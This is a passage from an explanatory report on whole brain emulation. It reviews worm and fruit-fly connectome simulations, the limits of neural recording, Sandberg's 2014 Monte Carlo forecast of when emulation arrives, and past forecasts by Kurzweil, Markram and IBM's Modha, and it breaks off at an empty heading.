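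The missing measurements were only part of the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues report that few of the worm's neurons are thought to fire spikes. The others seem to signal by gradual changes in voltage, so a standard spiking model does not suit them. Worms of the same age and sex can also differ in 40–50% of their synaptic connections, and nobody knows how much these differences matter.

The worm also makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can carry signals between cells not connected by a synapse. Biologists have identified 461 pairs of peptides and matching receptors. No model described by Zanichelli and colleagues includes neuropeptide signaling.

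Randi and colleagues (2023) directly tested how well the worm's wiring predicts its signals. They used light to activate one neuron at a time (optogenetics) and recorded how others responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head, signals often travelled differently from what the connectome would suggest, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside the synapses. This is the best evidence so far that a connectome alone does not determine what a nervous system does.

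### OpenWorm and Nemaload

Two projects tried to build a working simulation of a worm in the years after the roadmap. OpenWorm, an open collaboration that began in 2011, aimed to simulate the entire animal, from ion channels to muscles and the fluid around the body. The team had electrical recordings for only a small fraction of the worm's ion channels and estimated the rest from related channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but it cannot find food by smell, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn, all of which real worms do. As of 2018, its neurons controlled the body but received no sensory signals from it.

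David Dalrymple's Nemaload project, which ran from 2011 to 2013, tried to get the missing numbers from living worms with optogenetics. In 2011 Dalrymple wrote on the forum LessWrong that it would be extremely surprising if the problem were still open in 2020. Nemaload ended without producing an emulation, and the problem is still open.

Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the failures of this period mainly to immature tools. Biologists had first used optogenetics in worms in 2005, and large-scale recording had barely begun. The worm bends and squashes its neurons as it moves, so software kept losing track of which neuron was which.

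Dalrymple's forecast matters because it concerned the easiest animal available and came from someone working on the problem. It was wrong by at least six years. Neither scanning nor hardware explains the error, since the connectome was already 25 years old and the simulation needed little computing power.

### The best worm models so far

BAAIWorm (2024) builds on OpenWorm and adds the feedback from body to brain that OpenWorm lacked. It has 136 neurons divided into compartments, with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm crawls in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical.

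The team checked its neuron models against electrical recordings from five real neurons, and gave each remaining neuron the properties of whichever of the five had a similar function. The strengths of the synapses came from an optimisation program rather than a scan. The program adjusted them until the activity of the simulated neurons rose and fell together as it does in recordings. The match between model and recordings is weak evidence that the synapses are right, because many other sets of strengths might fit equally well. The model includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons.

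Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings of brain activity from 284 worms, without modeling the biology. Given a worm's recent activity, the networks could predict up to about the next 20 seconds. The error fell steadily as the data grew. If that trend continued, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the result would be a simulation in the roadmap's sense, because it would match the activity without reproducing its causes.

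### A spiking model of the fly brain

Models based on the fly's wiring have done better than those based on the worm's, even though the fly has several hundred times as many neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues published the most influential fly model in *Nature* in 2024. It covers more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and uses simple spiking neurons in which the effect of each input fades over time.

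Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how little the model needs besides the wiring. All the neurons have the same resting voltage, threshold and delay. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is

wᵢⱼ = k × sⱼ × Nᵢⱼ

where N is the number of synapses between them, s is +1 if neuron *j* excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them, and k is a constant for the whole brain. Shiu and colleagues set k by trial and error. They took N from the connectome and inferred s from the images.

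To test the model, the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons and noted which others fired. They compared the results with experiments on living flies. In some of these, they switched on the predicted neurons with light and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis to feed. They did the same for the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. By their count, roughly nine in ten of the predictions they could check were correct.

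This is the most encouraging result in the field, because one might have expected a level 4 model with one adjustable number to produce noise. But the tests were on feeding and grooming, which are close to reflexes, with a short chain of neurons leading from a sense organ to a muscle. Knowing which cells connect may be most of what is needed to predict behaviour like this. The model doesn't include learning, hunger or arousal, and its neurons all rest below the firing threshold, so none of them fire until someone stimulates the model.

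### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that used this brain model. The Decoder covered the launch under the headline *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, and the company also said it had "uploaded" a fly.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. In the video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom when virtual dust settles on it, and then eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the software turns events in the virtual world into activity in the sensory neurons, runs the brain model, and passes the output to a simulated body with 87 joints.

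The output comes from a handful of the fly's over a thousand descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from the brain to the body. Two of the handful control turning, another controls forward speed, and others trigger grooming. The engineers decided by hand how much a given firing rate should turn the fly. Separate walking controllers, not the brain model, move the legs, and their developers had trained them to imitate real flies. The virtual fly has eyes, but Eon Systems calls the visual activity "decorative" because it has almost no influence on what the fly does.

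The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes the walking somewhat differently, saying that Eon itself used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Either way, the walking comes from a trained network, not the connectome. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told the magazine that any random network connected to this body in the same way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, calling the model "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggesting "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead.

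### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this objection in *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected a model of the *C. elegans* connectome to a virtual fly body, then used reinforcement learning to train another network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The virtual body walked very much like a real fly, although worms have no legs and their wiring did not evolve to control them.

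Realistic movement is therefore poor evidence that the brain model behind it is realistic. Eon's brain model still contributes something, since the connectome determines when the fly turns, grooms or eats. But a company that credits the connectome for the fly's behavior needs to show that the fly behaves worse when the wiring is scrambled.

*The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (Collins, 2018) describes such a comparison for Flysim, an earlier simulation of about 20,000 fly neurons, with connections estimated from the neurons' positions. Activity was more stable and more varied with this wiring than with random wiring. Eon has not published an equivalent test.

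### Flies that play video games

Another wave of demonstrations followed the release of the male fly connectome. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* presents the map as a way to learn how nervous systems perceive the world and react to it. By mid-September 2026, programmers had also used it to make virtual flies that played the rhythm game Beat Saber and traded cryptocurrency, and Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported versions for Doom and Super Mario 64.

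Mineault, a neuroscientist, looked for the source code of these projects and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the programs he could inspect had no complete loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration's creator said it had learned a single track and could not play others, so it was hardly using what it saw. In some projects, a flexible trained program added on top of the connectome produced most of the behavior. In others, training passed through the connectome itself. Mineault found these entertaining but thought the connectome was irrelevant.

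His more general objection applies to Shiu's model too. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how much current each one passes, how long the signal takes, or the electrical properties of the cells.

One hobby project does connect a simulated fly brain to a body and feed the body's movements back to the brain. boat.horse's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a simulation of all 166,700 neurons in the male connectome, with the same neuron settings as Shiu's model. A webcam serves as its eyes, and its motor neurons drive a small walking machine whose motion sensors supply the fly's sense of balance. The simulation runs about one and a half times faster than real time on an ordinary gaming graphics card, so Sandberg and Bostrom were right that computing power would not be the obstacle to simulating a fly.

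### How the models score on the roadmap's scale

On the roadmap's scale of success, a functional emulation shows basic brain-like activity, and a species-generic one shows the full behaviour and learning of its species.

| Model | What it reproduces | Nearest point on the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm | Crawling | Organism simulation |
| BAAIWorm | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical | Organism simulation |
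| Shiu and colleagues | Responses in feeding and grooming circuits | Brain database, with parts of a functional emulation |
| Eon's embodied fly | Steering, grooming and feeding | Organism simulation |
| Game-playing flies | A trained task | None beyond the connectome they use |

Shiu's model comes closest to an emulation. It includes nearly all of one brain's neurons and that brain's connections, and it works on the timescale of spikes. But it treats each neuron as a single point, its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons, its synapses never change, and no chemicals modulate its signals. It also has no spontaneous activity, so it can't be asleep or awake, as a functional emulation should be. No model has reached the species-generic level, which requires learning.

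### The limits of recording a living brain

Researchers would need to infer much less from the scan if they could record every neuron in a living brain and fit the model to the recordings. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has done this for any animal. Their standard is to record more than 90% of the neurons at the same time, clearly enough to show single spikes.

Neither of the two main methods for recording neural activity combines precise timing with broad coverage. Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond but reach at most a few thousand neurons. Calcium imaging covers far more. Researchers give an animal's neurons a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does during activity, and film the glow through a microscope. But the glow fades slowly and the microscope takes only about 1 to 30 images a second, so individual spikes blur together.

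| Animal | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|
| Worm | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | About a million, or 1% of the brain |
| Human | Very small patches, in hospital patients |

Recordings usually last minutes or hours, and the animal's head is often clamped in place. In one of the largest worm studies, researchers filmed about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each, at fewer than two images a second. Sensors that react to voltage instead of calcium can show single spikes. They have recorded tens of thousands of neurons in zebrafish, but only for short periods. Most of the brain's chemical signals don't show up with any of these methods.

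The amount of data that recordings capture each second has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, or tenfold every eight or nine years. If the number of neurons recorded grew at that rate, recordings would cover all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain around 2041. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect this, because recording has physical limits. For example, brain tissue scatters light, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. They expect whole-brain recording at this resolution to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future. Connectomes don't face these limits, because a preserved brain can be scanned years later.

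Recording alone would also not always show which neurons affect which. If two neurons are always active together, the first may excite the second, or both may receive signals from a third. To tell these apart, researchers have to switch a neuron on or off and see what changes, as Randi and colleagues did in the worm.

Researchers have also usually recorded neural activity in one animal and mapped the connectome of another, so they cannot check whether a particular synapse has the effect its appearance suggests. Two exceptions are the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, where researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons before slicing the tissue, and the larval zebrafish that Harvard, Janelia and Google are mapping. But even these maps show little about which molecules are at each synapse.

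### Predicting function from structure

If nobody can record a whole human brain, most of the numbers in a human emulation will have to come from the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where both can be measured, and applying that relationship to large brains. They describe the general problem as unsolved, but researchers have made real progress on parts of it.

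The clearest success is inferring a synapse's sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits, from images. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a synapse's appearance gave only a coarse indication of its neurotransmitter. In 2024 Eckstein and colleagues published a neural network that distinguishes six of the fly's transmitters in electron microscope images, which people could not do reliably by eye. It identifies the transmitter correctly for about 94% of neurons. Shiu's model depends on this result.

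Connection strength is harder to determine, but Lappalainen, Turaga, Macke and colleagues got round the problem by using knowledge of what a circuit does. They set out to build a model that would behave much like the fly's visual system, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. They fixed the wiring of 64 cell types according to the connectome, then found the missing connection strengths and response times by training the network to detect motion in videos, as this part of the brain does. The model's neurons responded much like real ones in 26 earlier studies, although the model had not been given any recordings of neural activity.

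This worked partly because the fly's eye consists of hundreds of repeated units, so one set of numbers works for all of them, and partly because biologists already knew the task. Nobody can state the task of most regions of the human cortex precisely enough to train a network on it. The roadmap's plan was meant to work without such knowledge.

Zebrafish research has had a smaller success, with models based on the wiring of the circuit that holds the eyes in position accurately predicting its activity. Overall, structure appears to contain a good deal of information about function in specialised circuits. How much it contains elsewhere is an open question, though the results of Randi and colleagues suggest that in the worm it contains too little to predict function.

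### Missing detail or missing effort?

One explanation for the slow progress is that connectomes omit something essential. Turaga told The Transmitter that connectome models lack the biophysical properties of neurons and the chemicals that modulate their signals. Collins argued similarly in 2018 that an insect emulation would need realistic models of each neuron's branches and ion channels (level 5) as well as the wiring. In the most pessimistic version of this explanation, there is no scale separation, so no added level of detail would be enough.

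The usual reply is that hardly anyone has tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The Nemaload project lasted two years. In 2021 Stephen Larson, who had long led OpenWorm, called for a dedicated institute for worm research because no laboratory had all the necessary skills. No such institute exists yet. In 2023 another group proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to every input. The experiments would take thousands of hours, and the group has not published a budget.

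The record favours the reply over the most pessimistic view. If scale separation failed, a detailed model should behave wrongly however carefully its builders measured the properties they put into it. Nobody has built such a model, so none has failed. The worm models used borrowed or fitted numbers, which could by themselves explain their shortcomings. Shiu's model is mild evidence for scale separation, at least in simple circuits, because it predicts which neurons respond while ignoring nearly everything inside the cell.

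The milder claim, that wiring is not enough, has much better support. The worm's peptides carry signals that no connectome shows, and those signals would matter however well funded the research was. If human emulation needs the brain's chemistry in full, it needs level 6, and the computing power for that is expected much later. Emulation could need much less computing power if a few slowly changing quantities per neuron captured the effect of these chemicals, but nobody has tested this in any animal.

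Lack of effort does not excuse the roadmap's optimism either, because a forecast of a technology's arrival has to allow for how many people will work on it. Sandberg and Bostrom knew that few people were working on how to infer a cell's function. They were right that people could attempt to emulate an invertebrate in 2008, but without recordings or a way to infer the missing numbers, an attempt was unlikely to succeed.

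### What a worm or fly could prove about humans

A faithful emulation of a worm would show that the whole procedure can work at least once. Researchers could then remove details one at a time, such as peptides or gap junctions, and see which removals made the behaviour go wrong. This would replace the 2007 workshop's poll with an experiment, although only for the worm. The worm's graded signals and heavy use of peptides make it an odd guide to a brain that relies mostly on spikes.

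The fly is closer, since its neurons do fire spikes. Collins thought an insect emulation was achievable within 20 years, or by about 2038. The connectome it requires already exists, but no one has built the detailed models of each neuron that Collins also considered necessary.

Success with a fly would leave out much of what makes a human brain difficult to emulate. Flies are very similar to one another, so researchers can measure a type of cell in one fly and use the result in a model of another. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that researchers would probably have to treat every neuron in a mammal as unique. Mineault adds that a fly's wiring largely determines what its circuits do, whereas much of what mammalian cortex does is learned. A rule that predicts synapse strength well enough to reproduce a fly's feeding might be far too crude to preserve a person's memories.

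For this reason, the most informative small experiment would probably be the one in the roadmap's insect milestone. If researchers taught a fly to avoid a smell, scanned its brain, and found that the emulation avoided the smell too, they would have shown that a scan can capture something an individual has learned. Researchers could not attempt this with any existing fly model. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the cause might be the scan, the inferred connection strengths, the neuron model or the learning rules.

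Sandberg and Bostrom expected that if interpretation or neuron modelling were the last problem to be solved, progress from simple animals to humans could be sudden, because the necessary scanners and computers would already exist. Today's scanners and computers are already good enough for the fly. For the mouse, computers are probably fast enough to run a spiking model, but there is no connectome. For humans, scanning alone would take decades at present speeds and prices. A breakthrough in turning scans into models today could therefore lead quickly to an emulated fly, but mouse and human brains would still have to be scanned first.

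## The 2014 model that gave a probability for each arrival date

The 2008 roadmap gives dates only for the computer, not for scanning a brain or turning the scan into a working model. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) combined all three into one set of probabilities for the arrival date. Its best-known result is a 50% chance of human emulation by 2064, if it ever arrives.

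In a Monte Carlo model, a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a range the modeller finds plausible, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The share of runs that end in a given result is the model's probability for that result. The method shows what a set of guesses implies but doesn't make the guesses more accurate. Sandberg calls the inputs "the author's own guesses" and tells readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt".

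### One run of the model

Sandberg starts each run by drawing a level of detail at random around level 5, in line with the consensus at the 2007 workshop. The result is usually within one level of 5. He then uses the roadmap's figures to determine how much processing an emulation at that level needs. Next, he draws a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion. Each tenfold step is equally likely, so a third of the projects have less than $10 million to spend and a third have more than $100 million.

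The run then projects the future price of computing. Sandberg fitted curves to historical data that Koh and Magee had published in 2006. The curves are S-shaped on a logarithmic scale, so computing power per dollar grows at an increasing rate, then slows and levels off. He chose this shape because physical limits must eventually end exponential growth. Each run fits its curve to a different random sample of the data points, so the curve varies. Computing is ready in the first year when the budget is large enough to buy the amount required. In some runs the curve levels off too low and computing is never ready.

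In the model, scanning and neuroscience start on the same date, some time in the 30 years after 2014. That date is when laboratories move from scanning small samples to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. Scanning then takes about ten years, as the Human Genome Project did, with a standard deviation of ten years.

Sandberg uses "neuroscience" to mean learning to turn scans into working models. He gives this a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years, and calls it the hardest part to estimate. Forecasters normally look at how long similar projects took, but nobody will know which projects are similar until much of the work is done.

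The emulation arrives at the latest of the three dates:

arrival = max(computing, scanning, neuroscience)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the emulation must be at level 5, which needs 10²² FLOPS by the roadmap's estimate, and the project has $100 million for a computer. The project must wait until a dollar buys 10¹⁴ FLOPS, which happens in 2055 on the roadmap's commodity trend, a simpler projection than Sandberg's curves. Suppose also that large-scale scanning research starts in 2026, scanning takes 12 years and neuroscience takes 24. Scanning is then ready in 2038 and neuroscience in 2050, but the emulation has to wait for the computer until 2055.

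### The results of 100,000 runs

Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. In two appendices, he reran it with different assumptions about computing. One uses an older dataset, published by the economist William Nordhaus in 2001, and the other replaces the S-curve with an exponential that never levels off.

| Computing curve | Median arrival | Middle half of dates | Computing never sufficient | Computing last | Neuroscience last | Scanning last |
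|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, 2006 data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% of runs | 56% | 35% | 8% |
| S-curve, 2001 data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% of runs | 32% | 51% | 17% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | none | most runs | few | few |

In the main version, the chance of emulation before 2040 is 2.4%. With the older data it is 10%.

The arrival dates leave out the runs in which computing never becomes cheap enough. If we count those runs, the main version gives a 40% chance of emulation by 2064 and reaches 50% in the early 2070s. With the older data, more than half of the runs fail, so the chance never reaches 50%. Only about a quarter of these runs produce an emulation by 2059, the median date among those that succeed. That median is earlier than the main version's, probably because slow computing tends to make a run fail instead of giving it a late date.

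Even these lower figures assume that emulation is feasible. No run of the model includes the possibility that brains aren't computable or that scans miss something essential. Sandberg thinks nobody can estimate how likely that is. A reader who thinks emulation has a 50% chance of being feasible would halve the figures again, which leaves a 20% chance by 2064.

People often wrongly credit the 2064 date to the 2008 roadmap. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues attribute to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap an estimate of "approximately 50 percent probability of WBE by 2064". The roadmap gives no probability for any arrival date. The figure comes from the 2014 paper, which the review does not list among its references. The review also omits the condition that emulation arrives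 at all.

### What moves the median

The choice of computing curve matters most. Using an exponential instead of an S-curve makes the median arrival date 51 years later, although Sandberg writes that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically". The delay is surprising because an exponential has no ceiling, but it occurs because computing improved unusually fast after 2000. An S-curve can follow that fast growth and continue it for decades before levelling off, whereas a single exponential averages it with the slower decades before.

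On the roadmap's commodity trend, moving the level of detail up or down one from level 5 shifts the computing date by 19 to 26 years. The model uses the roadmap's uncorrected requirements, and correcting them would halve the gap between levels 4 and 5.

A budget of $1 billion instead of $1 million makes a difference of 19 years on the same trend, about as much as one level. The start date for scanning research can shift a run by up to 30 years, but in the 56% of runs where computing arrives last, it has no effect unless the shift is large enough to make something else arrive last.

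### How the inputs look in 2026

Computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than the S-curves but far faster than the exponential ones. The median S-curve reaches 7.7 × 10²⁰ million instructions per second per dollar in 2100. Getting there from the roadmap's 2007 price takes a tenfold improvement every four or five years on average, even though the curve levels off. On the exponential curve, an arrival date of 2115 implies a tenfold improvement only every 13 years, assuming a level 5 model and a $30 million computer, which are roughly the middle of Sandberg's ranges.

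Epoch AI found that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, which is a tenfold increase every 5.8 years. For leading supercomputers since 2008, the rate is a tenfold increase about every 6.7 years. Earlier estimates of the tenfold time for processors and graphics chips, collected in an Epoch AI review, ranged from about 6 to 15 years. There is no sign so far that growth is levelling off.

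If these recent rates continue, the same $30 million will buy enough computing for level 5 around 2059 in 64-bit arithmetic, or around 2049 if 16-bit arithmetic is accurate enough. The corrected level 5 requirement is ten times lower, which would make both dates six or seven years earlier. These dates roughly support the model's main version and are strong evidence against the exponential one.

The $1 billion limit on budgets already looks too low. At $40,000 per chip, xAI's Colossus cluster cost about $4 billion. The limit also stays fixed, so a project in 2100 has no more to spend than one in 2014. The 20% failure rate depends on both this limit and the ceiling in the S-curve. Sandberg concedes that a sufficiently rich civilisation might pay for more computers. If budgets could grow, many of the failed runs would succeed, which would raise the chance that emulation ever arrives. It could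 also make the median later, because those runs would mostly have late dates.

The processing requirement also leaves out memory, because Sandberg assumed that computers would have enough of it years before they were fast enough for an emulation. Memory and the links between chips are now tighter limits than processing speed, so the model's computing dates may be too early even where its growth rate is right.

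Of the model's inputs, the one for scanning looks most clearly wrong. If the start date is equally likely to fall in any of the 30 years, the technology to scan a human brain is ready by the end of 2026 in about one run in eight. It is ready by about 2040 in half the runs, and in three quarters it is ready before 2049, the earliest year in the range that Collins, Huffman and Koene give for expansion microscopy.

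The American mouse-brain programme BRAIN CONNECTS, launched in 2023, is perhaps the closest so far to the industrial effort Sandberg had in mind. If the effort began with that launch, the model would put a human scan at around 2033. By then, the programme aims only to have the tools to map a mouse brain.

The model also puts no limit on the cost of scanning, as Sandberg mentions. At current equipment prices, Schons's cost estimate for the first human connectome is a hundred times the largest computing budget in the model. A cost limit would delay scanning in many runs, so it would be the last requirement to arrive in more than 8% of all runs.

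Nobody can check the neuroscience input in the same way, because its range is so wide that twelve years without a solution are easily consistent with it. At Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, Sandberg still listed the interpretation of scans among the field's challenges. In 2014 he had suggested that progress in scanning and progress in neuroscience would probably each speed up the other. The model leaves out this effect, apart from the shared start date. Including it would make some of the dates earlier.

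### Why it matters which requirement arrives last

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom already thought that the three requirements were unlikely to be ready at the same time, and that the last one to be ready would determine how much warning people had. The 2014 model adds an estimate of how many emulations people could afford to run when the first one became possible.

If sufficient computing power is the last requirement to be met, researchers will be able to emulate small brains before they can afford to run larger ones, so people will have years of warning from animal emulations before the first human one.

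The first human emulations would also be scarce. In these runs, the first one takes the project's entire computing budget, so it costs between $1 million and $1 billion. Sandberg suggests that emulations start to compete with human workers at roughly $1 million each, about a thousandth of the cost at the top of that range.

Electricity could delay emulation further. In most runs, an emulation uses far more energy than a biological brain, and in some it uses more than all the electricity the world produced at the time of the paper. The model leaves out the cost of that energy, so the earliest dates in runs limited by computing may be too early.

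If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, the step from simple animals to humans could be sudden, as the roadmap warned. The 2014 paper adds that the field might seem to make no progress for a long time before that, so most people would have stopped watching it. By then computing would be much cheaper than emulation required, so many copies could follow immediately.

If level 4 turns out to be enough in the invented run, the requirement falls to 10¹⁸ FLOPS by the roadmap's estimate, and $100 million buys a suitable computer in 2030. The necessary neuroscience still isn't ready until 2050. By then, on the same commodity trend, $1 million pays for about 13 emulations running at once. The owner could instead run fewer emulations faster than real time, as far as the software allows.

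The typical surplus in Sandberg's runs is less than a thousand emulations per $1 million, but the top quarter of outcomes reach several billion and the top tenth reach 10¹⁶, more than a million for every person alive. He doubts how seriously to take these high figures, and the computing curves are a good reason to doubt them. In one curve out of twenty, a dollar in 2100 buys at least 3 × 10⁵² instructions per second. According to a footnote in the paper, the physical limit for a kilogram of matter is about 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Even at one bit per instruction, a dollar would have to buy hundreds of kilograms of computer running at that limit.

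If scanning is the last technology to be ready, the first scans may be so expensive that only a few people's brains serve as templates for a large number of emulations. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out in 2008 that a rich funder can buy more microscopes or computers more easily than an understanding of neurons. Governments and companies could therefore speed up or delay emulation by choosing what to fund if scanning capacity or computing is the limit.

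The evidence since 2014 makes it less likely that computing will be the last requirement to be met, at least if level 4 or a simple form of level 5 is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain model with five compartments per neuron would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, if the links between chips are fast enough. The worm and the fly are further evidence, since computers can easily run models of them but nobody has emulated either animal.

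A surprise is less likely than this might suggest, because a breakthrough in neuroscience would still leave a human brain to scan, and a scanning project that cost tens of billions of dollars and took years would be hard to miss. The surplus of cheap copies is more plausible. Schons puts the hardware for the simplest human model at about 20,000 graphics processors, or $800 million at $40,000 each. If performance per dollar keeps growing tenfold every 5.8 years, the same hardware will cost about $55,000 in 2050, and $1 million will be enough for 18 emulations. People might then know years ahead that the first emulation was coming, but have very little time between the first copy and a great many. If emulation needs the chemistry of level 6, computing will probably be the last requirement to be met, and animal emulations would give a longer warning.

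## Forecasts by individuals and surveys of experts

Sandberg's 2014 model calculated a date from guesses about scanning, neuroscience and computing. Most other forecasters have simply named a year. The best known is the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who told an audience in 2009 that a brain could exist in a computer within ten years. His later project received €607 million.

Some of these forecasters predicted a computer that is fast enough, some a simulation with as many neurons as a brain, some a model that behaves like a brain, and some a copy of a particular person. Only forecasts with early dates have come due, so the record so far consists mostly of optimists' forecasts.

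### Kurzweil's computers and nanobots

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made several forecasts with specific dates in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Rathi (2022) summarises his reasoning in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. Kurzweil estimated that the brain handles about 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second and that each takes about 1,000 calculations to model, so a full emulation needs 10¹⁹ calculations a second, which happens to equal the roadmap's corrected requirement for level 4. He thought that modelling what each brain region does, without modelling every neuron, would need only 10¹⁶, and expected computers to reach that speed by 2020.

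Rathi counts this as a success because Fugaku, the fastest supercomputer in 2021, was almost fifty times faster. But Kurzweil expected in his book that this much computing power would cost about $1,000 by around 2020. Even in 2025, $1,000 bought only a four-hundredth of the computing power he expected, based on a price of $40,000 for an AI chip that performs a petaflop.

Kurzweil expected that by the 2020s there would be nanobots, about a hundredth of a millimetre across, that could enter a living brain and scan it from the inside. Nobody has built one that can do this, and the roadmap's main scenario does not depend on non-destructive scanning. Kurzweil expected the first uploads of people around the end of the 2030s. That date has not passed, but there is no sign that the nanobots it depends on will be built soon.

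### Markram's ten years

Markram's Blue Brain project began in 2005 as a partnership between IBM and the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland. Its eventual goal was a biologically accurate software model of the human brain. Fitzgerald (2006) reported in *Mind over matter* that Markram conceded this was still more than a few years away.

Three years later, at the TED conference in Oxford, Markram (2009) gave a date. In *A brain in a supercomputer*, he said "We can do it within 10 years" and promised to send a hologram to speak to the audience. The talk begins with the aim of a detailed, realistic model of the human brain, so the forecast was for a working model that could hold a conversation, not a copy of a particular person. The NZ Herald reported a slightly narrower forecast, for an artificial human cortex.

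Markram had reason to be confident. His team had spent 15 years cataloguing the neurons of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and four years building a model of one small column of it from a rodent. The equations for neurons and synapses already existed, and he told the audience that the team needed only a handful of them and a very big computer. Simulating each neuron took about one laptop's computing power, so the column needed 10,000 laptops or one Blue Gene supercomputer.

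In the same talk, Markram said that the human neocortex has about a million columns. Simulating all of them in the same way would take a million times as much computing as simulating one. On the roadmap's optimistic supercomputer trend, computers improve about 500-fold in ten years and a millionfold in 22. Larger machines than Blue Brain's already existed, so money could have closed part of this gap, which Markram did not mention.

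In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project for one of its two largest research grants. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Markram said during the project's first year that it could simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. This moved his forecast from 2019, the date he gave in his TED talk four years earlier, to about 2023.

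In 2014 the project's three-person executive committee, which included Markram, cut much of the research on cognition, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a protest letter, which later gathered almost 800 signatures. The board replaced the committee in 2015. By the time the project ended in September 2023, about 500 scientists had worked on it. They had produced an atlas of some 200 brain regions, models that help surgeons plan epilepsy operations, and a software platform called EBRAINS, but no simulation of a whole human brain.

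Blue Brain continued separately until the end of 2024. In 2015 it released a simulation of 30,000 rat neurons. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) describes the project's largest partial rat model, which has 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the number in a rat's brain.

Ten years after the TED talk, *The Atlantic* published *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019). Markram told the magazine that "political resistance" had slowed the work and gave no new date. The Human Brain Project received only about 60% of the billion euros it had been promised, but the full billion would not have paid for a wiring map of the whole brain. In 2019 nobody had published such a map for even a cubic millimetre of human cortex.

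Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not part of the project, told Scientific American that it might not have won its grant without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If so, the ten-year forecast was partly a funding pitch, and it is weak evidence even of when Markram's supporters thought the work would be finished.

### IBM's cat and the quarrel over it

In November 2009, four months after the TED talk, Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. The simulation had about 1.6 billion neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses, and ran hundreds of times slower than real time. It won the Gordon Bell prize, a leading award in supercomputing.

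Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, with copies to reporters, calling the announcement a "scam" and a "hoax". The underlying disagreement was about the level of detail. Modha modeled each neuron as a single point with simplified spikes (level 4), while Markram divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments (level 5). Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* (2010) notes that neither group's simulation behaved anything like a cat. Both lacked senses and movement, and their activity looked more like sleep or epilepsy.

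Modha predicted that by 2019 the largest supercomputer would be able to simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time. Markram gave the same year for a simulation that he promised would be able to talk. Scientific American concluded that the two apparently agreed on the date, though Modha was forecasting only the size and speed of a simulation.

Modha's forecast came closer to being right. IBM's simulation on Sequoia passed the human neuron count in 2012, seven years early, but ran more than a thousand times slower than real time. According to Schons, the Digital Brain of 2024 was still 120 times slower than real time.

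The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung thought Markram's letter damaged Markram's own case. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from one of his books in Scientific American, Seung points out that anyone can solve a huge number of equations and call the result brain-like. Markram had no agreed test of success either. Blue Brain's neurons were realistic, but nobody had a connectome of the cortex, so the software placed synapses at random where the branches of two neurons touched. Biologists had already found cases where real neurons don't follow this rule.

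Seung still thought emulation might work, but he gave no date. It would need a connectome and a good model of each type of neuron, and the models alone would take many years.

### Longer estimates

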